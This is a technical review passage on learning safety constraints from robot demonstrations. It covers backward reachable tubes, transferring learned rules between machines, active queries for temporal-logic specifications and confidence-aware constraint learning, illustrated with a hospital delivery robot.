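Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, account for this margin. Their learner receives many runs of one plan, each with different disturbances. It compares the runs to work out how the demonstrator corrects errors, then recovers the planned path. It then uses the KKT conditions to find constraints that would make the plan optimal under the worst possible disturbances. In simulations with 100 demonstrations each, the method accurately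 recovered obstacles for several systems, including quadcopters. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's 2020 method, which assumes noise-free recordings, failed to find the true constraints in the test that compared the two.

Chiu and colleagues also analyse recordings that become corrupted on their way to the learner. Let K be the demonstrator's true correction rule and K̃ the one the learner recovers. If the errors in each run's recorded controls and observations both have a size below ε, then

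‖K̃ − K‖ ≤ ρ(‖K̃‖ + 1)ε

where ρ depends on how many runs there are and how much they vary. For a given K̃, halving the corruption halves the bound. A similar result covers the planned path. Both results assume linear movement and enough varied runs. Tracking a position in two dimensions at 31 points in time, for example, takes at least 63 runs.

Neither result limits the error in the constraint itself. In the simulations, that error was small when there was little corruption and grew gradually as corruption increased. But a small recording error can sometimes make an active constraint look inactive. For example, a porter might prefer to walk at 1.5 metres per second but obey a limit of 1.45. If the recorded speed is 0.05 too high, the porter appears to walk at the preferred speed, and the recording no longer reveals the limit.

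The analysis also assumes that every run follows the same plan and that the plan obeys the rules. It therefore covers gusts of wind and faulty transmissions, but not a pilot who chooses to fly somewhere forbidden.

### Demonstrators who want different things

Demonstrators with different goals can produce recordings that look inconsistent even when nobody makes a mistake. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* reports that its algorithm, MOCI, infers constraints from such groups much more accurately than earlier methods. On a grid of 25 squares, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues'. If a learner marks each square as either banned or open, an error of 0.25 means about six wrong squares, and 0.027 means fewer than one on average.

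But another test in the same paper suggests that separating the groups explains little of this improvement. The researchers ran MOCI on 50 sets of runs from two simulated walkers with different preferences, once with a single set of reward weights and once with two. Using two lowered the error only from 0.0267 to 0.0233, a much smaller difference than the variation between sets of demonstrations. Precision and recall each rose by no more than 0.02. MOCI may outperform the method by McPherson and colleagues mainly because it learns the reward from the demonstrations, while their method takes the reward as given.

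MOCI also assumes that everyone obeys the same hard constraints. In a hospital, surgeons may enter the operating theatres but porters may not. If the recordings include both groups, MOCI cannot learn the ban for porters, because surgeons routinely enter the theatres, and so the learned rule lets the robot enter too.

Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues for this situation. It estimates which demonstrator probably produced each run, groups the runs accordingly, and infers separate constraints for each group. This could restore the porters' ban, but it leaves less data for each group. If each trip has a 5 percent chance of crossing a harmless square, the chance that no trip crosses it is 0.6 percent for 100 trips, but 36 percent for each group if those trips are split evenly into five. The method could also put a careless porter's trips in their own group, making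 the shortcut through the theatres look permitted for that porter.

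## Why do learned constraints fail in a new environment?

Suppose the hospital's owners copy the robot's learned rule to a second hospital with the same floor plan and the same prohibitions. The rule bans the theatres, the west corridor and the basement, and leaves the isolation ward open. The rule did little harm in the first hospital, where the robot could always use the east corridor. In the second hospital, builders have closed the east corridor for repairs.

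| Route to the surgical ward | Minutes | Actual status | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the operating theatres | 4 | forbidden | banned |
| East corridor | 5 | closed for repairs | open |
| West corridor | 5 | allowed | banned |
| Down through the basement | 7 | allowed | banned |
| Through the isolation ward | 9 | forbidden | open |

The learned rule bans both routes that the robot is actually allowed to use. The shortest route it permits now crosses the isolation ward, which the rule should have banned. When the west corridor was open, the shortest permitted route did not go near the ward, so the missing ban had no effect. If the learner had found the ban on the ward but kept its spurious bans, the robot would have had no route.

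The rule is just as accurate for each square in the second hospital as it was in the first, but the closed corridor changed which of the rule's errors the robot encounters.

This rule was wrong from the start. But a rule that suits the demonstrator can also fail on another machine that needs more room to stay safe.

### The moments before a violation

Suppose a porter pushes a heavy trolley towards the closed isolation ward at 1.5 metres per second. The trolley can slow by at most 0.5 metres per second each second, so it needs 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres to stop. When the trolley is two metres from the door, the porter hasn't broken the rule yet but can no longer avoid breaking it.

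Control engineers call the states in which the violation has already happened the failure set, F. The backward reachable tube also includes the states from which the system can't be sure of escaping:

BRT(F) = all states from which, whatever the driver does, some disturbance can force the system into F

A disturbance is anything other than the driver's input that moves the system, such as wind. The size of the tube depends on the machine. A light trolley that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs only 0.375 metres to stop, so its tube is much smaller in the same ward.

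Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that a learner can't distinguish the failure set F from the tube using safe demonstrations. Their lemma compares an expert who must avoid F with one who must avoid the whole tube. Both rules permit the same policies, because F is part of the tube and entering the tube would lead to F. The best policy is therefore the same under either rule.

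The lemma assumes that entering the tube always leads to failure, which is true only under the worst possible disturbance. Under a milder disturbance, a driver might cross part of the tube and get out again. The recordings would then show that part as safe, and the learned set would be smaller than the tube.

Their theorem describes what an ideal learner recovers in one round of Kim and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint:

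1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that seeks reward but also acts somewhat randomly. This policy has some chance of visiting every state.
2. The expert also acts somewhat randomly but obeys the true constraint. The expert never enters the tube and has some chance of visiting every state outside it.
3. The learner trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets of visits. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

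ĉ(s) = ln(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. If the learner spends 2 percent of its time in a state and the expert spends 4 percent, the score is −0.69. If the expert spends only 0.01 percent there, it is 5.3. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite. The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

The theorem needs the expert to visit every safe state at least sometimes. If porters never use the west corridor, the corridor's score is also infinite, and the learner can't tell it apart from the theatres. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Pooling demonstrations from several tasks helps, because the expert then needs to visit each safe state in only one of them.

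If the assumption held, unlimited recordings would remove the hospital robot's errors, because porters would sometimes take the west corridor and would never enter the isolation ward, while the unconstrained learner sometimes would. But the learned set would still contain the extra states in the tube, no matter how many recordings the learner had.

### Two cars and one obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state was its position and heading. It moved forward at a speed of 0.6 by default, and the driver could speed up, slow down and turn. Disturbances could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

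The agile car could change its speed and its rate of turning by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the sluggish car by only 0.7. An agile car facing the obstacle could therefore reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance could push it forward. The sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1, so a strong disturbance could push it into the obstacle.

For each car, the researchers trained expert programs that were given the obstacle's location, and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm for five rounds. Separately, they calculated the true tubes from the equations of motion on a grid of eight million cells. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and in the plots each car's learned set resembled its true tube.

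Qadri and colleagues also measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over three random seeds, but published the scores only as a bar chart. According to the caption, the scores compare the learned set with the true failure set. High scores would therefore show that the learned set matched the obstacle, so the evidence that it matched the tube comes mainly from the plots. They attribute the classification errors to poor coverage in parts of the space. They stopped at about 200 tasks because each one required training a complete driving policy.

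*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* reports some supporting results from other systems. With an inverted pendulum, the learned constraint correctly marked most of the failure set as unsafe, along with states that lead to failure. For a simple robot that could stop instantly, no other states led inevitably to failure, so only the obstacle itself was unsafe. The learned constraint covered the obstacle but also marked areas farther away as unsafe, because the demonstrations clustered around the obstacle.

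The same paper used the learned constraints to train safety filters, which adjust a controller's commands when those commands look dangerous. The table compares these filters with ones trained on the true labels. Each filter ran on the same kind of machine that its demonstrations came from, so these errors arose without any transfer.

| Machine | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goals reached, learned labels | Goals reached, true labels |
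|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier experiments often used agile systems, which can stop or turn almost instantly. For these systems, the tube and the failure set are nearly identical, so the methods appeared to recover the failure set in general.

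### Giving one machine's rule to another

A tube warns the machine it belongs to before a violation becomes unavoidable, and it can speed up training by ruling out hopeless states. Problems can arise when another machine uses it. Qadri and colleagues consider three kinds of transfer, which the table illustrates with trolleys moving towards the ward at 1.5 metres per second.

| Demonstrator's trolley | Robot that inherits the rule | Distance at which the learned rule applies | Distance the robot needs to stop |
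|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, slows by 0.5 m/s each second | Stops instantly | 2.25 m | 0 m |
| Stops instantly | Heavy | 0 m | 2.25 m |
| Medium, slows by 1 m/s each second | Heavy | 1.13 m | 2.25 m |

A constraint learned from a sluggish demonstrator makes an agile robot too cautious. The robot in the first row may not exceed 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre from the door, or half that speed at 25 centimetres, although it could stop on the spot. In a narrow passage, the constraint might leave no route. If a sluggish car's tubes around two trees overlap, the learned constraint forbids a gap that an agile car could drive through safely. Qadri and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis by assuming that some policy can satisfy the transferred constraint.

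The constraint learned from a fully agile demonstrator is the failure set. By the lemma, a sluggish robot that plans to avoid this set will behave as if it had been given its own tube, so the constraint doesn't make it over-cautious. This holds only if the robot plans far enough ahead. The heavy trolley takes three seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second. A controller that looks only a tenth of a second ahead checks 15 centimetres of travel, so it would detect the problem far too late.

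Qadri and colleagues again conclude that a sluggish robot is over-cautious when it uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile demonstrator. The robot has to stay out of the demonstrator's tube, so it must also avoid every state from which it might be unable to do so. They correctly note that the full set of states it must avoid contains the robot's own tube, but the two may be identical, in which case the robot is not over-cautious.

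In the third row, a heavy robot that starts braking 2.25 metres from the door has slowed to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away. At that speed, the medium trolley's tube reaches only half a metre from the door. The robot stays outside that tube all the way, so it needs no extra room. This holds whenever the demonstrator's tube lies inside the robot's, as Qadri and colleagues assume here, because a robot that stays out of the larger tube also stays out of the smaller one. The learned constraint could make the robot more cautious only if it contained errors or if the tubes only partly overlapped, for example because the demonstrator brakes well but turns badly and the robot does the reverse.

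All three conclusions come from theory. Qadri and colleagues' experiment shows that the two cars' learned sets differ, but they did not train either car with the other's constraint, so they did not measure how much worse it would do.

### Intersecting constraints from several machines

As a possible remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under varied dynamics, learning a constraint from each set, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. This intersection should approximate the failure set because it would exclude states that are dangerous only for a sluggish machine.

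Combining machines helps more when they have different weaknesses. If their tubes are nested, the intersection is the smallest tube. For example, combining the heavy, medium and light trolleys would give the light trolley's 0.375 metres, so demonstrations with the light trolley alone would have done as well.

Intersection also removes spurious bans but makes missed bans more likely, because the combined rule keeps a ban only if every learned constraint includes it. Suppose five learned constraints err independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly banning a certain harmless square. The intersection then has only a 0.2 percent chance of banning it. But if each constraint has a 90 percent chance of correctly banning a certain forbidden square, the intersection has only a 59 percent chance of banning it.

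Qadri and colleagues left this idea for future work, and nobody appears to have published a test of it for constraints. The closest work concerns rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can determine the expert's reward. Its learner first requests demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then chooses the dynamics that would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

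When a reward is learned from demonstrations under varied dynamics, the loss from using it provably shrinks, after enough rounds, roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This holds even under the least favourable of the available dynamics. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. These results make it plausible that varying the dynamics would also help with learning constraints, which a hospital could do cheaply by loading porters' trolleys with different weights. But the proof assumes a reward of limited size, so it does not cover hard bans, which act like infinitely large penalties.

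### An ant's rule on other bodies

Anwar and colleagues transferred a learned constraint to other machines. They learned it from a simulated four-legged ant that earned reward for moving away from its starting area but was not allowed to go below position −3. They then applied it to an ant with two disabled legs and to a point robot. The point robot earned reward for moving counterclockwise around a circle of radius 10. About 40 percent of that circle lies in the forbidden area, so the ban restricted the point robot at least as much as it had the original ant.

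The experiments compared the paper's method with two others. One trained an ordinary classifier to separate the expert's runs from those of an unconstrained agent. The other adapted GAIL, an imitation method, by adding a learned penalty to the known reward. Each transfer was run with five random seeds.

With the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method, both new robots earned about as much reward as an expert. With the constraints from the other two methods, the robots never broke the true rule, but they earned less than an agent that ignored constraints, even though that agent could collect only part of the possible reward because each run ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the constraints from these two methods forbade too much.

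The GAIL method had matched the proposed method on the original ant in both reward and violations. GAIL's spurious constraints evidently did little harm to the ant's own task but interfered with the new ones. The original robot's good performance was therefore poor evidence that the constraints would transfer.

Two simplifications made the successful transfer easier. A point robot has no legs, so the researchers retrained the constraint using only the ant's horizontal position. This removed joint angles and other details of the ant's body, on which the learner might have based a spurious rule. An engineer can do this only after deciding that the true rule concerns position. The true rule was also a single straight boundary, much simpler than a hospital's rules.

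Qadri and colleagues suggest a similar approach: learning constraints from features that mean the same thing for every machine. Distance from the ward door is one such feature. Using it would not alone remove the tube, because a porter with a heavy trolley also stays farther from the door when moving fast.

### A ban and a penalty after the move

A learned rule can also fail when rewards change, depending on whether the learner recorded a ban or a penalty. In Liu and colleagues' example, the expert takes a detour worth 9 instead of a shortcut worth 10. A ban and a penalty both explain this choice, but they can lead to different routes once the detour loses value.

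The expert's choice shows only that the penalty is greater than 1. The table shows how much that leaves open.

| Reward lost by taking the detour | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 5 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the demonstrations) | detour | detour | detour |
| 2 | shortcut | detour | detour |
| 6 | shortcut | shortcut | detour |
| No detour exists | shortcut | shortcut | no route |

Replacing the hospital robot's bans with penalties would soften the spurious bans but also weaken the real one. The porters gave up one minute by avoiding the theatres, so that penalty must be more than a minute. They gave up nothing by avoiding the west corridor, so any penalty above zero explains why they avoided it. Suppose the robot learns a penalty of 3 minutes for the theatres and 0.3 for the west corridor. In the second hospital, the west corridor counts as 5.3 minutes (5 + 0.3) and the theatres as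 7 (4 + 3), so the robot correctly takes the west corridor. If the theatre penalty is only 1.2 minutes, the theatres count as 5.2, and the robot drives through them. Either theatre penalty would have sent the robot down the east corridor in the first hospital.

Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Hugessen and colleagues that learns the reward and penalty as a single function and trains the robot on it. This makes training more stable, but the result is harder to transfer to new tasks. Someone could convert the penalty back into a constraint, but that requires finding the right multiplier, which is equivalent to solving the constrained problem the method avoided.

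A ban on a place is independent of both the rewards and the way the system moves, as Liu and colleagues say of the constraint in their example. But a ban learned from demonstrations may instead cover states such as "two metres from the door at 1.5 metres per second", and Qadri and colleagues' result shows that such a ban depends on how the demonstrator's system moved.

### Separating the rule from the task

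A learned constraint can contain part of the original task. If all the demonstrations head for the same goal, the learner may treat anything that leads away from it as forbidden. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes transferable constraint learning (TCL), a method designed to prevent this.

TCL doesn't need to know the demonstrator's reward in advance. It first learns one overall reward r that explains the demonstrations, and then splits it into two parts:

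r = r_task + r_rest

An engineer lists the features that the task part, r_task, may use, such as the positions of a tray and its goal. Using only these features, the method accounts for as much of the demonstrated behaviour as possible by choosing r_task so that a policy based on it alone behaves as much as possible like one based on r. The remainder, r_rest, becomes the constraint. For a new task, the engineer supplies a new task reward, and the robot must keep −r_rest below a limit at every step.

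The method sets this limit to the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, so the transferred rule permits everything the experts did, and a single bad step by an expert could loosen the rule everywhere. The remainder can also still include habits, because it contains whatever the task features can't explain. For example, if the listed features describe only the distance to the goal, the porters' preference for the east corridor would end up in the constraint.

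The researchers tested TCL on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations for each:

| Task | True constraint | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an object on a tray | Keep the object within 15° of upright | 6,000, with three types of object |
| Following a wall | Stay between 0.1 and 0.15 from the wall | 100 random curves |
| Wiping a surface | Keep the contact force at 0.8 or more | 100 random curves |

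TCL had the lowest violation rate in the new environments for every task. In the tray task, it succeeded in up to 89.1 percent of trials. With two objects absent from the demonstrations, it outperformed the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by as much as 72 percent. That method and two others performed similarly when the start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations, but their success rates fell drastically with the new objects.

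One of these methods keeps every feature within the range recorded in the demonstrations. A new object may need a tray movement outside that range to stay upright, but the rule would forbid this safe movement. Two adapted imitation methods, including the GAIL method that had failed on the point robot, had the lowest success rates. The researchers again attribute this to constraints that forbade too much.

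In a separate, more direct test for leftover parts of the task, the researchers calculated the correlation between the true task reward and each method's learned constraint in 100 simulated environments where an agent had to reach a point. The correlation was near zero for TCL and much higher for the other methods, which supports the explanation that their constraints contained part of the original goal.

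With TCL, a real robot arm also learned to carry a bar-shaped object from 16 demonstrations and then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it too far. The paper describes this as a demonstration and gives no success rate. The arm trained for two hours with each algorithm instead of reusing its old policy, so it still had a good deal to learn even with the transferred constraint.

TCL did much worse when the rule concerned the order of events. In 2025, Cho and colleagues, some of whom had developed TCL, compared it with their newer method, which learns temporal-logic formulas. They trained each method on one set of environments and tested it on others. In navigation, the test space was 1.5 times larger and the coloured regions had moved. In another task, a gripper had to insert a peg while keeping it in contact with the hole. The hole was tilted by at most 10 degrees in training but by 45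 or 90 degrees in the tests.

In the new environments, TCL and the four other older methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9 percent of runs on every task, except for an imitation learner in a wiping task, which often avoided violations by getting stuck at the start. The formula learner had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3 percent of runs with the peg.

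Most of the violations with the peg were slight, and a run counted as a violation even if it broke the rule only for a moment. Cho and colleagues also blame the policy, because their training method lets a robot trade a little compliance for more reward. Among runs that fully satisfied one of the learned peg formulas, 11.2 percent broke the true rule. For a navigation task that required visits to red, green and blue regions in that order, the figure was 18.5 percent. The learned formulas were therefore too permissive, but much of the failure with the peg probably came from the policy not following the learned formula.

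## How can a wrong rule be found before it is used?

A nurse who knows the building could correct the hospital robot's rule with four answers: the west corridor and the basement are open, and the operating theatres and the isolation ward are closed. But it is hard to know what to ask, because a building has hundreds of places and a rule about order applies to infinitely many possible runs. The robot's rule also fits every recording, so the data don't show where the errors are.

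### Asking about runs on which the rules disagree

When several rules fit the demonstrations, a learner can look for a run that one rule accepts and another rejects, and ask a teacher whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two rules. The learner can also get negative examples this way without anyone committing a violation.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) built such a learner for temporal-logic formulas. It starts with ten labelled traces, lists every formula that agrees with the labels, up to a size limit, and takes the smallest as its hypothesis. It then searches for a trace on which the hypothesis and a rival formula disagree, and asks the teacher to label it. The learner discards every formula that contradicts the new label, often far more than one. If no trace separates the two formulas,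 they are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher.

In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The learner hypothesized that a delivery must follow every pickup, while a rival hypothesis also forbade a second pickup before the delivery. The learner asked the teacher about the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The teacher rejected it, which exposed the missing constraint.

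Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas with a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. Twenty formulas applied to any sequence of events, and sixteen to small simulated environments such as a taxi service and an office. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it succeeded in all 180 runs. After the first ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels for the unrestricted formulas and 2.5 in the environments. Searches generated up to 5.1 million formulas, but 22 answers would leave about one if each answer halved the candidates.

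Stopping early was much less reliable. When the learner checked only the three highest-ranked rivals before finishing, it succeeded in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in the environments, depending on how it ranked them. These rivals were often the same hypothesis written differently, so comparing them with it gave the learner no question to ask.

Random testing missed most of these failures. In the environments, the early-stopping learner returned 135 wrong formulas across all the rankings, and 300 random test runs per formula exposed only 21 of them. The others gave a different result from the true formula in at most 0.2 percent of random runs. A rule that is wrong in 0.2 percent of runs has a 55 percent chance of passing 300 random tests, so asking one well-chosen question is a better check than watching a robot make 300 ordinary deliveries.

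But questions of this kind can't expose an error that all the candidate rules share. With the four automata that fitted the washing traces *ab* and *aab*, where *a* is a wash and *b* an entry, the learner first asks about *b*, entering unwashed. The teacher rejects it, which eliminates the two loosest automata. The learner then asks about *aaab*, and the teacher accepts it, which eliminates the strictest. The remaining automaton wrongly forbids a second entry, but the learner stops because there is no other candidate to compare it with.

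If the learner had first asked about a second entry, *abb*, the teacher's approval would have eliminated every automaton except the one that allows everything, and the robot could then have entered without washing. Truthful answers from the same teacher would therefore have left the learner with either a spurious constraint or a missing one, depending on which question it asked first.

Roy and Huang's guarantee therefore requires the true formula to be among the candidates. In their experiments they set the size limit one above the true formula's size, which nobody would know in practice. Setting a higher limit makes the search much slower. For formulas of size seven, a run took about eight seconds with a limit of eight, but a test run with a limit of nine took 70 seconds and generated 31.4 million formulas.

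In the simulated environments, the learner could also ask only about runs that were possible there. In the taxi task, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent on every possible run, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. Either formula therefore counts as correct. The difference would matter if someone used the rule in a service where passengers may already be on board, but no question in the first environment could have revealed it.

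### A question about the fork and the spoon

The dinner-table learner wrongly required the fork before the spoon. A robot that is unsure about this clause could lay the table in any of these ways and ask whether the result was acceptable:

| Order of placement | Rule with the clause | Rule without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner plate, small plate, bowl, knife, glass, mug, fork, spoon | accepts | accepts |
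| Bowl, small plate, dinner plate, knife, glass, mug, fork, spoon | rejects | rejects |
| Dinner plate, small plate, bowl, knife, glass, mug, spoon, fork | rejects | accepts |

Only the third order is worth asking the teacher about. If the teacher accepts it, the clause is spurious. If the teacher rejects it, the clause stays, because the two rules could differ only on the position of the fork.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) showed that a robot can choose such questions for itself. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate formula and looks for the run whose chance of being acceptable is closest to 50 percent. It carries out that run on the table and asks the teacher whether it was acceptable. For example, to find out whether a plate must be placed before a bowl, it places only the bowl.

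A wrong rule can be rejected with fewer answers if the learner asks early. Under the scoring used in the dinner-table study, one accepted run with the spoon first counts about 40 to 1 against the clause. After two demonstrations that happen to place the fork first, the clause is favored by only 4 to 1, so one such answer turns the odds against it. After all 71 demonstrations, it would have taken about nine. Roy and Huang's learner treats labels as certain, so it would need only one answer at any stage, but one mistaken answer could permanently eliminate the true formula.

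Shah and colleagues compared learners that asked questions with learners that received the same number of extra demonstrations. They ran 200 random simulated tasks for each number of questions from one to six. The learners that asked questions ended up closer to the true rule, but both groups were about equally confident. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations had made the second group sure of a rule that was too strict.

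They also had 27 people each teach a real robot to set a table, using two demonstrations and three answers. After each person's teaching, the robot set the table correctly in all three test runs. But its most probable formula matched the true rule for only 14 of the 21 people who taught a fixed layout and two of the six who taught a layout with optional pieces. A robot that tries to satisfy many candidate formulas can obey a spurious clause without setting the table incorrectly, so the test runs could not reveal this error.

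### Choosing where the demonstrator starts

For forbidden regions, the learner can ask for a new demonstration between two places that it chooses. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, released in December 2025, repeats four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the points where existing demonstrations press against the constraint, and draw several possible constraints from it.
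2. For each possible constraint, find the point on its boundary where the model is least certain.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path should touch the real boundary near that point.
4. Record a demonstration between them and update the model.

In the hospital, this could mean asking a porter to carry something between two rooms on opposite sides of the isolation ward. The direct route runs through the ward, so a detour would be strong evidence of the ban, unlike an ordinary trip to the surgical ward.

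The researchers compared chosen starts and goals with random ones, and then tested whether the learned constraint classified sampled points correctly. Their published accuracies imply these numbers of errors:

| Simulated system | Points tested | Errors with chosen trips | Errors with random trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
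| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | about 220 | about 1,560 |

Both kinds of error became rarer. Random trips had already located most of each obstacle, and the chosen trips mainly corrected its edges.

The simulated demonstrators' only preference was to minimise distance. A porter who dislikes a sloping corridor will avoid it whichever endpoints the learner chooses, so this check can fail to remove a spurious constraint learned from that habit. The algorithm also needs permitted endpoints, but it can only estimate which ones are permitted. The published settings accept endpoints that the model rates as safe with a probability of just 55 percent, or 30 percent for some starting points. A porter could give useful information by refusing to start inside a closed ward, but the algorithm learns only from completed trips.

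### Explaining the rule in words

A learner may need fewer labels if the teacher can describe part of the rule. In the pickup example, Roy and Huang's learner needed 20 labels on its own, but 16 after the teacher explained that a delivery should follow each pickup. Across the full set of formulas, a learner that used a correct hint about the type of rule to narrow its search needed 10 percent fewer labels for unrestricted traces and 16 percent fewer in the environments.

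Wrong hints hurt more than correct hints helped. Narrowing the search with a wrong hint about the type of rule reduced successes from 100 to 74 of 100 unrestricted runs, and from 80 to 43 of 80 runs in the environments. A wrong hint that named specific events reduced successes to 58 of 100. The learner widened its search only if no formula fitted both the hint and the labels, but a wrong formula often fitted both.

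A hint is safer if the learner uses it only to decide which rivals to compare first, because the learner still considers every formula. With this approach, all 180 runs succeeded even when the hints were wrong, but correct hints saved almost no labels.

A language model can answer questions in place of the human teacher. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) reused the grid where a robot must avoid lava, reach a recharging tile and, if it gets wet, dry off before recharging. They gave a language model a written description of the task and asked it whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable. The program used the answers and two demonstrations in the same search for a short automaton that makes the expert's behaviour unsurprising.

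Without the language model, the search failed to find an automaton that scored as well as the true one in the allotted rounds. Scores tended to improve as the program could ask the model more questions, and many runs recovered the exact automaton. Even with a complete description of the rules, the program still needed 5 to 15 rounds of comparing candidate automata with the demonstrations. When the description left out the drying rule, the better of the two versions of the program could largely compensate, because the demonstrations showed the robot taking a detour after slipping into the water, which implied the rule.

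The language model did worst when the program accepted only "yes" or "no". It often wrote that it was unsure and then answered anyway, and these guesses added features to the automaton that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported. Allowing "unsure" as an answer improved the results. The option can't help when the model gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt, as in one published exchange where it checked a sequence against only the first of the three rules before accepting it.

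The model in those experiments, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, is far weaker than the models of 2026, so its error rate is little guide to theirs. A more capable model would still lack facts that nobody has written down. It might reasonably predict that an isolation ward is closed to deliveries, but it would have no way to determine whether this hospital keeps its basement open.

In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) had a language model write whole formulas from recorded traces and a written explanation. When none of the formulas fitted the traces well enough, their program, Janaka, blanked out parts of the best ones and used a mathematical solver to fill the gaps. Janaka improved the formulas in 12 of 17 test cases, and the researchers judged that 16 of the final formulas expressed the intended rule well enough.

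One of their examples shows how a repair can replace one error with another. The intended rule was that whenever users log in, they stay logged in until they log out or the session expires. The language model's formula required this at only one moment, so any moment when nobody logged in satisfied it. Janaka changed "at some point" to "always" but also made the requirement repeat forever after the first login. If the log records logging out as a single event, a user who logs out and stays away breaks the repaired rule.

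The repair still greatly improved the formula, raising the researchers' grade from 0.75 to 4.25 on a five-point scale. In a home-security example, however, the repair raised the formula's fit to the traces from 1.72 to 4.97 but lowered its grade from 3.75 to 2.50. The solver was improving the fit, which can move a formula further from what the person meant, and someone has to read the result to notice this.

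### Planning with several possible rules

When nobody is available to answer questions, a robot can avoid committing itself to one rule. Shah and colleagues tested this with the 25 formulas that their learner had inferred from 30 table-setting demonstrations. The planner earned reward for each formula it satisfied and lost reward for each one it broke, in proportion to the formula's probability. They compared this planner with ones that considered fewer formulas, in 20,000 simulated runs each:

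| Formulas the planner considered | Runs that broke the true rule | Different placement orders used |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable one | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Three most probable | 13 | 4,882 |
| Four most probable | 5 | 4,253 |
| All 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The planner that used only the most probable formula, which lacked an order requirement, broke the true rule in half of the runs. Adding the next two formulas nearly eliminated the violations, even though the true formula ranked fourth and so was not among the three. Together, the two added formulas evidently supplied the missing order requirement.

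However, the planner that considered all 25 formulas was less flexible. It used fewer than a third of the 6,720 permitted orders, probably in part because the less likely formulas contained spurious clauses. This hardly matters when setting a dinner table, but a hospital robot that obeyed every suspected ban might find no route to the surgical ward.

Considering several formulas also doesn't help if none of them contains the necessary prohibition. And when two formulas conflict, the planner follows the more probable one, because the reward doesn't depend on how much harm a violation would cause. In one of the researchers' small examples, the planner always visited a place that one formula required, although two others with a combined probability of 20 percent prohibited it. If the place were an isolation ward, a 20 percent chance that entry is prohibited should probably be enough to keep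 the robot out.

### Choosing a level of confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that lets an engineer choose a confidence level in advance, such as 90 percent. The method aims to return a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

For each possible run, a neural network weighs up how far the demonstrations suggest that the run is acceptable. It expresses this as two counts, one of evidence for and one of evidence against. The counts define a range of plausible values for the probability that the run is acceptable, and the learner uses a value near the bottom of the range. If k pieces of evidence favour the run and none count against it, the value at confidence level λ is

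(1 − λ)^(1/(k + 1))

| Evidence in favour, k | Value at 50% confidence | Value at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The rule is therefore strictest where demonstrations are scarce, and it becomes stricter when the engineer requires more confidence. If the resulting policy earns less reward than the engineer needs, the method reports that there are too few demonstrations for that level of confidence. The engineer can then collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence.

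In tests with a simulated walking robot, raising the confidence level from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward. At 80 percent confidence, fewer than 20 percent of runs had a violation with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with each increase in demonstrations. At 70 percent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 percent for four of five simulated robots, all but the one that balanced a pole on a cart.

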